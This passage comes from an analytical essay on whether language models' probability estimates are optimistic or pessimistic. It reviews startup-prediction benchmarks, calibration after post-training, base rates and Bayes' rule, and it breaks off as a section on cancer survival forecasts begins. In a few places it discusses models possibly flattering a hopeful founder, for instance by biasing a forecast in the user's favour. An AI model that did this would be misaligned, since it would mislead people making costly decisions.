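| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
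| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

Post-training lowered Skew in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. The comparisons for the two largest Llama models and for Mistral are less reliable, because before post-training those two Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and Mistral only 11% of the time.

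Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training determines whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic. They suggest that Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more, but they didn't test this. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences between reward models built on Llama and Gemma to the pretrained models, so another possibility is that two families respond differently to the same human comparisons.

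Cho and Koshiyama also reworded the situations to be about "you" or a close friend. In the two models they tested, this changed Skew by less than 2 points, which they take as evidence that sycophancy isn't the cause. But none of these versions contains an opinion for the model to agree with, so the test is weak evidence about sycophancy toward a hopeful founder.

### Why Skew cannot show optimism

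The larger problem is that Skew adds the chances of success and failure, so swapping them doesn't change the score. A model that gives the founder a 70% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure is more hopeful than one that gives a 50% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure, but both score +20.

Skew detects incoherence. A positive score means the model gives too much weight to whichever outcome the question names, and a negative score means it gives too little. Neither score shows which outcome the model rated more likely, so a hopeful answer can count as pessimistic. In the paper's opening example, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing it, which the paper calls pessimistic.

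The paper also gives separate averages for success and failure for six models, from a smaller set of runs. Subtracting the failure average from the success average gives a measure that does change sign when the outcomes are swapped.

| Model | Mean chance of success | Mean chance of failure | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
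| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Three of the five models classified as optimistic rated failure as more likely than success. Two of them, Gemini Pro 3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, leaned further toward failure than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the six classified as pessimistic. Differences of a point or two probably mean little, but these results don't support the claim that most models are optimistic.

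The odds a model states depend on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4-mini puts the chance of success at 57% on average when asked about success, but its answers about failure imply only 44%. A model with a positive Skew will therefore sound more hopeful to founders who ask "What are my chances of making this work?" than to founders who ask about the chance of failure.

The averages can also be compared between models, since all six judged the same situations. Splitting each model's inconsistency equally between its two answers gives success estimates of about 51% for Gemini Flash 3 and 46% for Gemini Pro 3.1. Either estimate could be too high or too low, because the situations are invented and have no actual failure rate. All six models would be optimistic if 70% of such plans failed in real life, and pessimistic if 30% did.

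For the eleven pretrained and chat pairs, the paper reports only Skew. The two answers from Llama-3.1-8B added up to about 102% before post-training and 122% after it. If the model started at 50% for success and 52% for failure, its success answer could have risen to 70%, which would make it more optimistic, or its failure answer could have risen to 72%, which would make it less so. The opposite shifts in Qwen and Llama are good evidence that post-training changes how models answer probability questions, but they don't show that it made Llama optimistic or Qwen pessimistic.

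Post-training also did not reliably make the answers more coherent. Skew moved closer to zero in five of the eleven models and further away in six. It moved further away in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, although Cho and Koshiyama write that post-training "compresses bias" in all five Qwen pairs.

### Comparisons with real outcomes

The income experiment by Cruz and colleagues compared models' probabilities with real outcomes. It included eight pretrained models and their post-trained versions, all from 2024 or earlier. In multiple-choice answers, the pretrained models gave nearly everyone a probability close to 50%. The post-trained models often gave probabilities near 0 or 100%, even when the facts provided about a person were too few to justify them. Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well before and after post-training, but its average calibration error rose from 20 to 27 percentage points.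 Calibration worsened in six of the eight pairs.

If the same thing happened with the founder's question, post-training would make the model more pessimistic. If the true failure rate were 80%, a pretrained model that answered near 50% would understate it, and a post-trained model that answered near 100% would overstate it. If the true rate were 20%, the pretrained model would overstate it and the post-trained model, answering near 0%, would understate it. A reward for confidence would produce this pattern, though the pattern doesn't show that such a reward was the cause.

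The pattern mostly disappeared when Cruz and colleagues asked the models to write down a probability, which is closer to what a user would see. The pretrained models now tended to be more overconfident than the post-trained ones. On the income question, post-training improved calibration in four pairs and worsened it in four. Multiple-choice answers alone therefore don't show how post-training affects stated probabilities.

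More recent work on questions with a correct answer is also mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after post-training and found that it raised accuracy by an average of 3.7% but raised expected calibration error by 13.1%. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models identify what a user's message is asking for, and found that calibration was worse after post-training in five of eight model pairs and better in three. Neither result concerns the chance that an attempt will fail.

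*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) is the best successor to the income experiment. It covers many more outcomes, using 31 datasets from areas including medicine and finance, but it includes only post-trained models. These were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and small models from Meta and Mistral. For GPT-4o mini, the median AUC was 0.72 and the median calibration error was 24 percentage points. On many tasks, a model's probabilities were too high or too low across the whole range, even when it ranked the cases well.

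A model that ranks outcomes well but states probabilities that are too high or too low overall could have been rewarded for encouragement, or it could just not know the base rates. The direction of the error also varied from task to task. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to label each outcome as good or bad for the person. A model trained to encourage people should overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones, whereas a model that doesn't know the base rates could err in either direction on both. Ren and colleagues don't report this comparison.

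Post-training may also affect how well models predict what people do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pretrained models with their post-trained versions on more than 10,000 human decisions in games such as bargaining and negotiation. In games with several rounds, the pretrained model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained models did better on one-round games and simple lotteries. The researchers suggest that post-training shifts predictions toward how people ought to behave and away from bluffing and retaliation.

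A startup depends on years of dealings with partners, customers and investors, so a similar shift could make a model worse at judging the founder's chances. But the study measured correlation, which, like the AUC, doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

Post-training can reward a model for how well its forecasts match real events, rather than for approval. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), this improved a model's calibration and made it give low probabilities more often.

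Comparing pretrained and post-trained models on real failure rates would be the most direct way to find out what approval rewards do. For many assistants, only the developer can make this comparison. Cruz and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o mini out of their paired comparisons because OpenAI hadn't released a pretrained version.

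## From a general failure rate to one person's chances

Even with an accurate failure rate for new companies, an assistant still has to estimate how far a particular founder's chances differ from the average. The founder will usually mention possible reasons to adjust the rate, such as ten years in the industry, a first customer or a strong belief in the product. Some of these should change the estimate a lot and others not at all.

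### How much one fact should count

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of people who start software companies end up earning more than they did in their old job, and count everyone else as a failure. Out of 1,000 founders, 100 succeed and 900 fail. Suppose 60% of those who succeed had a paying customer before they quit their job, compared with 20% of those who fail. So 60 founders who succeed and 180 who fail had an early customer. A founder with an early customer belongs to this group of 240, of whom 60, or 25%, succeed.

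Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly:

odds of success with the trait = general odds of success × (share of successes with the trait / share of failures with the trait).

The general odds of success are 1:9. An early customer is three times as common among successes as among failures, so the odds rise to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. It multiplies the odds here, as s/f did for missing failures.

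The early customer lowers the founder's chance of failure, but only from 90% to 75%. Enthusiasm may not lower it at all. If 90% of both successful and failed founders were enthusiastic, the enthusiastic group among 1,000 founders would contain 90 successes and 810 failures, and the chance of success would still be 10%. Like boldness in the earlier example, enthusiasm may still look like a good sign to someone who reads only about successful founders.

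A missing strength should lower the estimate. Of the 760 founders without an early customer, 40 succeed, or about 5%. The 240 founders with one succeed at a rate of 25%, which accounts for the other 60 of the original 100 successes, so the upward and downward adjustments balance out. An assistant that raises its estimate for every strength a founder mentions, but never lowers it for strengths the founder leaves out, will be too optimistic on average, even if it starts from the right base rate.

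It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. Founders with long industry experience, for example, tend to know more potential customers and to sign one early. If these three traits nearly always occur together, they are worth little more than one of them. With a likelihood ratio of 3 for each trait, a 10% chance of success should then rise to about 25%. Treating the traits as independent would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the chance to 75%.

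The rule also shows how much evidence a large adjustment needs. In the earlier example, an assistant had the 80% closure rate for similar companies but, after reading an enthusiastic description of one company, put its chance of closing at 30%. That estimate would be justified only if such descriptions were about nine times as common among companies that survive as among those that close.

### Choosing the past cases

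The calculation starts from the base rate of some reference class, and no formula picks the right class.

A narrow class resembles the founder more closely but contains fewer cases. If the true failure rate is 80%, a sample of ten companies will usually show a rate between 60% and 100%, while a sample of 1,000 will usually be within three percentage points of it. A sensible compromise is to start from the narrowest class that still has plenty of reliable data, then adjust for whatever the class leaves out. If the base rate already describes founders with an early customer, having one shouldn't raise the founder's estimated chance of success again.

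The choice of reference class also leaves room for wishful thinking, because a founder can nearly always find a class with a low failure rate. Choosing the class before looking at its failure rate makes wishful thinking harder.

Even research on reducing bias can discourage the use of similar cases. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent biases internally, using pairs of prompts that encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. For errors of judgment, the prompt meant to reduce bias included the warning that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance". This is reasonable advice about one or two memorable examples, but it is wrong about a thousand comparable companies, because their record is the best starting point the founder has.

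### Similar cases and the details of the plan

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky contrasted two ways of making a forecast. One, which later writers called the outside view, is to look at what happened in similar cases. The other, the inside view, is to work through the details of the particular case. People tend to prefer the inside view, and Kahneman and Tversky argued that this leads to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take even when they know that similar projects ran late.

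A founder's plan might have five steps: build the product, sign ten dentists, hire a salesperson, raise prices and break even. If each step has an 80% chance of going to plan once the previous ones have, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Someone who judges each step separately may find them all likely and conclude that the whole plan is likely too. The plan also leaves out events such as an illness, a partner leaving or a cheaper competitor. The failure rate of similar companies includes failures caused by such events, so nobody has to foresee them.

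The details still matter because they distinguish this founder from the average one. A forecaster can combine the two views by taking the base rate from similar cases and the likelihood ratios from the details. A detailed plan, for example, should raise the estimated chance of success only if founders who failed were less likely to have one than founders who succeeded.

Models seem to be good at avoiding one basic probability error. Cho and Koshiyama tested whether five models ever rated two events happening together as more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. In English, three of the models never did, and the worst, Mistral Large, did so 10% of the time. This doesn't show that models correctly multiply the probabilities of the steps in a long plan.

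### Whether models use a base rate they are given

In Kahneman and Tversky's classic test of whether people ignore base rates, participants read about Jack, a careful man of 45 who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles. In one version, his description was drawn at random from a set covering 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. In the other, the numbers were reversed. Participants gave almost the same probability that Jack was an engineer in both versions.

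The answers to the two versions should have differed a lot. If the description fits engineers twice as well as lawyers, the chance that the person is an engineer is 82% in the first version and 46% in the second. The odds of an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high in the first version, however well the description fits.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave this problem to language models 100 times each. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B answered rationally every time. Claude 3 Opus never did. Only 10% of its answers showed the usual human error, and the rest fitted neither pattern.

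The Jack problem was one of ten questions about beliefs, which covered errors such as expecting tails after a run of heads. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Across four companies' models, the newer large models were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than their predecessors. All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, so current ones may well do better. But the Jack problem is famous, and the models' training data probably includes many explanations of it. The problem also states the base rate and the reference class, which a founder asking for advice rarely does.

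A model can also give a stated base rate too much weight. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six pretrained models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. If a model gives a text a 50% chance of being AI-written when the stated share is 50%, its estimate should rise to 80% when the stated share is 80%. The pretrained models adjusted too little, and most of the post-trained ones adjusted too much. In this example, an adjustment half the correct size in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) would give 67%, and one twice the correct size would give 94%.

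If the same happened with failure rates, a post-trained assistant that looked up an 80% failure rate might underestimate the chances of a founder with real advantages. This is only a possibility, because judging who wrote a text is a very different task.

### Using base rates and criticizing others for it

Vitali and Banaji (2026) found in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* that models can use a base rate themselves and still object when someone else does. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. Both models rated the man as more likely to be the pilot, by a wider margin than human participants had in an earlier study. The models revised their estimates when told that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control.

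Later in the same conversation, the models read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. Person X said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on all four scales and Claude's was 1, while people's medians were between 3 and 4.

"Hypocrisy" may be too strong a word, because in a separate experiment the same two models answered in 99–100% of trials that no nurses perform surgery. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would have to be a doctor, so the man and the woman would be equally likely to be one, and Person X would be wrong. The models' low accuracy ratings are consistent with their own answers, but this doesn't explain why Claude also gave the lowest possible rating for fairness every time.

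These figures also make the experiment a weak test of Bayesian reasoning, because when the evidence is conclusive, the answer is 100% whatever the base rate. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, like the founder's early customer, would be a better test because the answer would depend heavily on the base rate.

An assistant giving advice might use the failure rate of people like the founder in its own estimate but avoid telling the founder that such people usually fail. Vitali and Banaji's experiments don't show that assistants do this, because they concern gender and occupation, where social norms are unusually strong.

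### One added sentence

OptimismBench includes a test of how much a single fact changes a model's estimate. Cho and Koshiyama added one favorable or unfavorable sentence to their invented situations. For a startup, the favorable fact was that it had kept several customers through multiple contract cycles, and the unfavorable one was that its expenses were growing almost as fast as its revenue.

Favorable sentences raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points and unfavorable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The total difference between the two was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet, the only two models tested. Cho and Koshiyama call this effect "narrative susceptibility". Despite the name, it isn't necessarily a flaw, because customers who keep renewing are real evidence that a business works, and an adviser who ignored them would give worse advice.

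Whether the models' estimates moved too far depends on how much such facts affect real outcomes. If the two estimates are equally far above and below 50%, a difference of 20.5 points means that the odds of success are 2.3 times as high with the favorable sentence as with the unfavorable one, and a difference of 25.8 points means they are 2.9 times as high. Researchers could compare these ratios with records of real startups. If companies with loyal customers have 2.5 times the odds of success of those with fast-growing expenses, the models were about right. A ratio of 1.2 would mean that their estimates moved too much, and a ratio of 10 would mean that they moved too little. OptimismBench can't show what the real ratio is because its situations are invented.

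The models' larger response to good news also doesn't prove that they are optimistic. In the earlier example, having an early customer raised the chance of success by 15 points and lacking one lowered it by only 5, because most founders don't have one. Any rare piece of good news should move the estimate further than its absence does. This reasoning applies only when the two facts are exact opposites, and some of the benchmark's pairs are not. One pair contrasts having ten years of industry experience with never having worked on a startup, but both can be true of the same founder.

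In a simpler test, researchers could describe the founder as having a trait that is equally common among successful and failed founders. Any consistent change in the model's estimate would be an error. They could also state the same fact in a cheerful tone and a flat one. A shift of 20 points in either test would show that irrelevant details or tone were affecting the estimate.

### More evidence in the same direction

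Another of the benchmark's tests can reveal errors without data on real outcomes. Its 96 questions come in sets of four, with stronger evidence of success in each question than in the one before. For example, a startup might have no customers in the first question, then one, then ten, then a hundred. The estimated chance of success should rise with each question, or at least not fall.

In English, the five models broke the expected order 28–33% of the time. For the three models that Cho and Koshiyama tested in all ten languages, the rate ranged from 26% to 47%, and was highest for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese. Random guessing would break the order about half the time, so these are poor results, particularly for models that almost never failed the test on combined events.

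The rates don't show how large the errors were. A fall from 61% to 60% counts as much as a fall from 60% to 30%, and small reversals could come from random variation between a model's answers. Averaging several estimates, a correction discussed later, would remove some of these reversals. The expected order may also be debatable in some cases, since a fact meant as stronger evidence of success can have a downside.

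Together with the added-sentence test, these results suggest that models may respond more reliably to whether news is good or bad than to how good or bad it is. If so, a founder with ten customers might get much the same estimate as one with a hundred. The two tests used different questions, so this needs to be checked by running both on the same cases.

### Planning and vivid examples in conversation

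Most bias tests ask a model a single question, but the founder may have been chatting with it about the company for some time. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested how an earlier message affects nine biases in eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered every question in a neutral wording and in one designed to trigger a bias, and the researchers scored the difference from 0 to 1. They asked the question on its own, after a neutral message from the user, or after a message that displayed one of the nine biases.

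A biased message raised the average score in six of the eight models, but only by 0.02 to 0.05, from starting levels between 0.34 and 0.44. Much of this increase was not due to the bias, since a neutral message also raised the scores of seven models, in most cases by more than a biased message did.

The planning fallacy was the only bias whose score rose consistently in all eight models, whichever bias the user's message displayed. A founder who chats before asking about a timetable might therefore get a different answer from one who asks straight away. The answer wouldn't necessarily be more hopeful, because the scores measure the size of the bias, not its direction.

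Vivid examples had less effect. Suppose the founder mentions a cousin who sold a software company for millions. If 200 of 1,000 similar companies survived, adding the cousin's gives 201 of 1,001, still about 20%. Counting it even once gives it too much weight if the founder mentioned it because it succeeded. Psychologists call the tendency to overrate such memorable cases the availability heuristic. This bias was one of the two that fell most when the user's message was biased rather than neutral.

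Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to resist obvious bias, but that the planning fallacy still affects them because users express it through timetables that are slightly too short instead of extreme claims. That could explain why a founder's short timetable affects a model's answer, but not why messages displaying the other eight biases also raised the planning fallacy score.

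## Predicted and actual success of startups

### How often startups fail

The earlier examples gave the founder an invented 80% chance of closing within ten years, which is higher than the real rate for new US businesses. Survival tables from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics show that about a fifth of new private workplaces close within a year, about half within five years and about 65% within ten. The tables leave out businesses without employees, but include new branches of existing companies.

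The failure rate of venture-backed companies depends heavily on what counts as failure. Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School studied more than 2,000 US companies that received venture funding between 2004 and 2010. He estimated that about three-quarters of such companies don't return their investors' money, 30–40% lose all of it, and more than 95% fall short of a projected return (Gage, *The Venture Capital Secret*, Wall Street Journal, 2012).

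Studies that test language models often define success much more strictly. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) counts founders as successful only if their company raises more than $500 million, or goes public or is acquired at a valuation above that amount. It puts the real success rate at 1.9%. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) covers products featured on Product Hunt, a website where people vote on new products. It counts a launch as successful if the company raised a Series A, usually its first large round of venture capital, within 18 months. Only 0.78% of launches met this test.

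| Group | What counts as failure | Period | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US workplaces with employees | Closing | 5 years | About 50% |
| New US workplaces with employees | Closing | 10 years | About 65% |
| US companies with venture capital | Investors lose everything | Not fixed | 30–40% |
| US companies with venture capital | Investors don't get their money back | Not fixed | About 75% |
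| US startups with early funding | No sale, listing or fundraising above $500 million | About 8 years | 98% |
| Products featured on Product Hunt | No Series A | 18 months | 99% |

People often say that nine in ten startups fail, and academic papers repeat the figure, sometimes adding that the failures happen within five years. That figure greatly overstates how many startups close, but it also overstates the chance of building a very large company. If a founder asks whether the business will still exist in five years, an assistant that answers "90% of startups fail" overstates the risk by about 40 percentage points. Text about startups can therefore make a model's advice too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, because it repeats a memorable statistic that doesn't fit the question most founders are asking.

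A startup success rate depends as much on which startups are counted as on how success is defined. In *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, Jang and Kaplan (2025) examined more than 8,000 startups that one early-stage venture firm had come across. Roughly 30% raised at least $1 million from some venture firm, compared with the 0.78% of Product Hunt launches that led to a Series A. The two outcomes aren't the same, but much of the gap is probably because startups that come to a venture firm's attention are already unusual.

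### What founders expect

Founders rate their chances of success much higher than the survival tables suggest. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% put their odds of success at 7 in 10 or better, and 33% put them at 10 in 10. Only 39% gave other businesses like theirs odds of at least 7 in 10. Poorly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones.

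These figures imply an average estimate of at least 67%, even if every answer below 7 in 10 is counted as zero. The survey is old, and success is not the same as survival, but owners who expect to succeed presumably also expect to stay open. About half of new workplaces close within five years, so the owners were probably too optimistic as a group. They were also less optimistic about similar businesses than about their own, as we would expect from the contrast between the outside and inside views.

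An assistant that simply adopted the typical founder's confidence would therefore understate the risk of closing.

### Picking out the most successful founders

Chen and colleagues gave nine models the anonymized profiles of 9,000 founders, most of whom had started US companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile listed the founder's industry, education, previous jobs and any earlier companies they had sold or taken public, but nothing about the new company's product or plan. The models labeled each founder as successful or unsuccessful. Because real successes are so rare, the researchers raised their share in the sample from 1.9% to 9%, or 810 founders.

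The paper reports what share of each model's picks succeeded and what share of the 810 successful founders the model found, which together give the number of picks. GPT-4o, for example, found 131 successful founders, who made up 29% of its picks, so it must have picked about 450 people.

| Model | Founders labeled successful | Share of these who succeeded | Share of the 810 successes found |
|---|---|---|---|
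| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 4,440 | 12.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 2,770 | 17.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 2,330 | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 449 | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 275 | 29.5% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 182 | 37.6% | 8.4% |
| o3 | 134 | 42.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 | 59.1% | 3.0% |

Three models predicted success for far too many founders, and six predicted it for too few. The first three were probably too optimistic. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted success for 49% of founders, but only 9% succeeded. If it predicted success only when it put the chance above 50%, its average estimate was at least 25%. The same reasoning gives averages of at least 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But these models may have used a lower cutoff to avoid missing a hugely successful company. With a cutoff of 10%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's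 average could have been as low as 5%.

The six models that picked too few founders weren't necessarily pessimistic. Hardly any founder has a better than even chance of building a company worth $500 million, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster with a 50% cutoff would also pick very few. About 54% of GPT-5's picks succeeded, which is consistent with such a cutoff. GPT-5's labels would have been the same whether it gave the founders it didn't pick an average chance of 1% or 30%.

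The sample's raised success rate also makes each pick look more reliable than it would be in practice. Bayes' rule can correct for this if the unsuccessful founders in the sample resemble those outside it. Founders picked by GPT-4o have about four times the odds of success of founders overall. That means a 29% chance of success at the sample's rate of 9%, but only about 7% at the real rate of 1.9%. For GPT-5's picks, the chance falls from 54% to about 19%.

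Even 7% would be better than the 5.6% success rate that Chen and colleagues give for leading venture firms, or the 3.2% for Y Combinator, a program for startups. They warn against reading too much into such comparisons, because investors choose from a different pool of companies and have to compete for the best ones.

### Forecasts made with the base rate supplied

PHBench is more useful for judging optimism because the models gave probabilities. Ihlamur and colleagues tested three of Google's Gemini models on 6,753 Product Hunt launches, 53 of which led to a Series A within 18 months. The models received 11 facts about each launch, such as upvotes, comments and team size, but not the product's name or description.

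| Model | Mean forecast | Number of successes this implies | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | about 88 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5% | about 34 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5% | about 34 | 0.73 |
| Actual outcome | 0.78% | 53 | |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was too optimistic, as it probably was in VCBench, and the two newer models were too pessimistic. Ihlamur and colleagues suggest that Google's post-training may have overcorrected for earlier overconfidence, but they didn't test this.

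However, the prompt stated that only 0.78% of launches lead to a Series A within 18 months. A model could have gotten the average right by repeating this number for every launch. The experiment therefore shows how models adjust a given base rate after reading the details of a case, not whether they could have estimated the rate themselves. All three models stayed fairly close to the given rate.

How much the errors matter depends on who uses the forecasts. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted an average failure rate of 98.7%, and the actual rate was 99.2%. That difference should hardly affect anyone's decision to start a company, but an investor who used the same forecasts to plan a portfolio would expect about 1.7 times as many successes as there were.

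The actual rate is also uncertain. The researchers identified funded companies by matching web addresses with Crunchbase, a database of companies and their funding, and this method misses some. If it missed 40% of the Series A rounds, the true rate would be 1.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average would be correct, and the newer models would be even further off.

Success rates also change over time. Among launches with public outcomes, 1.29% of those from 2020 led to a Series A, compared with 0.50% of those from 2022, after the funding boom ended. Using the 2020 rate to judge a 2022 launch would overestimate its chances by a factor of about 2.6. An assistant can therefore give a founder a published rate that was once accurate but no longer applies.

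### Why good ranking is not enough

Language models did well in a test whose answers nobody knew in advance. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested 19 models on 30 US technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Each model read anonymized summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. The researchers then ranked the projects by how many comparisons each had won and compared this ranking with the amounts the projects eventually raised.

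Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of 30 projects had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be perfect and 0 is what random guessing would give on average. It put 79% of pairs in the right order. Four versions of GPT-5 had correlations between 0.67 and 0.71, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were at about 0.35. Three investors with MBA training, working without AI or search engines, ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The combined judgments of 346 managers had a correlation of 0.19. The sample is small, so the differences between similar models mean little. A second round with 26 projects produced somewhat lower correlations, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were again among the best.

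These results don't show whether the models overestimated the projects' chances of success, because the models gave no probabilities and only picked the stronger project in each pair. Only 11 of the 30 projects reached their funding goals, but a model could have produced the same ranking whether it would have predicted success for all 30 or for none.

Even a perfect ranking by money raised wouldn't have separated the successes from the failures, because Kickstarter collects money from backers only if a project reaches its own goal. A music app raised $11,165 and passed its $10,000 goal, while an app that rates products for animal welfare attracted more, $13,172, but missed its $25,000 goal.

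The other two benchmarks show that a model can rank ventures well but misjudge how often they succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the Kickstarter projects best, yet in VCBench it labeled more than three times too many founders successful. In PHBench, a logistic regression ranked launches better than any of the Gemini models, with an AUC of 0.83. But PHBench trained it as though successes and failures were equally common, so its raw probabilities were far too high. Picking out the most promising launches required a cutoff of 97%, even though success occurs less than 1% of the time. An investor could use that model to decide which companies to look at first, but a founder who took its probabilities literally would greatly overestimate their chances.

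### Recognizing companies instead of forecasting them

Funding is only a rough guide to whether a business will last. Kleinert et al. had language models predict survival directly, using 171 pitches from real new ventures, and compared the models' answers with the money each venture raised, whether it was still operating later, and the judgments of human investors. The models' evaluations matched the fundraising results well. Their survival predictions also looked accurate, but largely because the models had already been exposed to online information about some of the ventures.

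Testing a language model on old startup pitches can make it look better at advising new founders than it is. Companies that survive keep generating news stories, customer reviews and job advertisements, and the training data of a model built several years after the pitch may include them. The model can then "predict" survival from those records without evaluating the pitch, but no such records exist for a company that hasn't started yet.

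VCBench gives an idea of how much recognizing founders can affect a model's predictions. DeepSeek-R1, without searching the web, correctly identified 17% of a sample of 300 successful founders from profiles with the name removed but other details left in. After full anonymization, it identified 1.3%. Of GPT-4o's picks, 46% succeeded when it used the less anonymous profiles and 29% when it used the final ones. Some of that drop may come from useful details that anonymization removed, although Chen and colleagues suspect that recognition was the larger factor. In small trials, they also found that models were about three times less likely to recognize unsuccessful founders. This is another consequence of missing failures, and it means recognition mostly helps a model identify successes.

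Kleinert et al. also varied the scientific, contextual and social information that accompanied the pitches. This information could improve the models' evaluations, but it could also lead to anchoring (staying too close to a number mentioned earlier) and herding (following other people's opinions). A founder who mentions that three friends have already invested might therefore get a more hopeful answer, even if those friends know nothing about the business.

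### Forecasts for investors and advice for founders

These studies mostly address an investor's problem. An investor with 500 applications needs to know which companies are the most promising, and can fund several of them. A founder has only one company, and needs to know whether its chances are good enough to justify giving up a salary.

VCBench and PHBench also define success as an investor would, so both would count a company that pays its owner well for twenty years without raising outside money as a failure. In *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, Katcharovski had language models score 600 pitches from the television show *Shark Tank* to predict which ones would get a deal. These scores are even further from the founder's question because they forecast investors' decisions, which can be wrong.

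None of the studies described here measures the advice a founder would read. They asked models to assess profiles, launch statistics or pitches. None had a user ask whether to quit a job and then compared the reply with how similar businesses fared. The OpenEstimate benchmark, discussed later, includes estimates of company funding, which aren't advice either. Research on how readily models praise users' ideas, also discussed later, is closer to what a founder would read.

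A model may give a founder advice that doesn't match the forecast it would give an investor. Researchers could test this by presenting the same pitch once as a stranger's company and once as the user's own, asking each time for a survival forecast and a recommendation. If the forecast were higher for the user's company, the model would be biasing its estimate in the user's favor. If only the recommendation became more encouraging, the model would be giving advice that its forecast didn't support.

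## Predicted and actual outcomes in medicine

Medical forecasts are easier to check than forecasts about startups because hospitals record deaths, fertility clinics count births, and researchers usually define success before they collect the data. When researchers have compared language models' forecasts with such records, the models have been too pessimistic more often than too optimistic. The clearest exception is that models overrate the benefits of new treatments after reading papers that exaggerate them.

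### Cancer survival

People newly diagnosed with cancer often want to know how long they are likely to live. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's models estimate this for lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic and prostate cancer. Their method, Survprompt, turns a patient's record into a short description with details such as age, the stage of the cancer and where it has spread. The model then estimates the patient's probability of being alive at six-month intervals over the next ten years. The main results are for GPT-5.6-Sol, which the researchers selected from nine models after a trial on separate patients.

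About 5,000 of the test patients came from MSK-CHORD, a public research dataset, and about 18,000 from Providence, a network of 51 US hospitals. The researchers compared GPT-5.6-Sol with a random survival forest, a statistical model they trained on other patients with the same cancer from the same source. GPT-5.6-Sol had no such training, but its estimates of individual survival times were often nearly as accurate. These are four of the ten comparisons.

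| Patients | Average error, GPT-5.6-Sol | Average error, survival forest |
|---|---|---|
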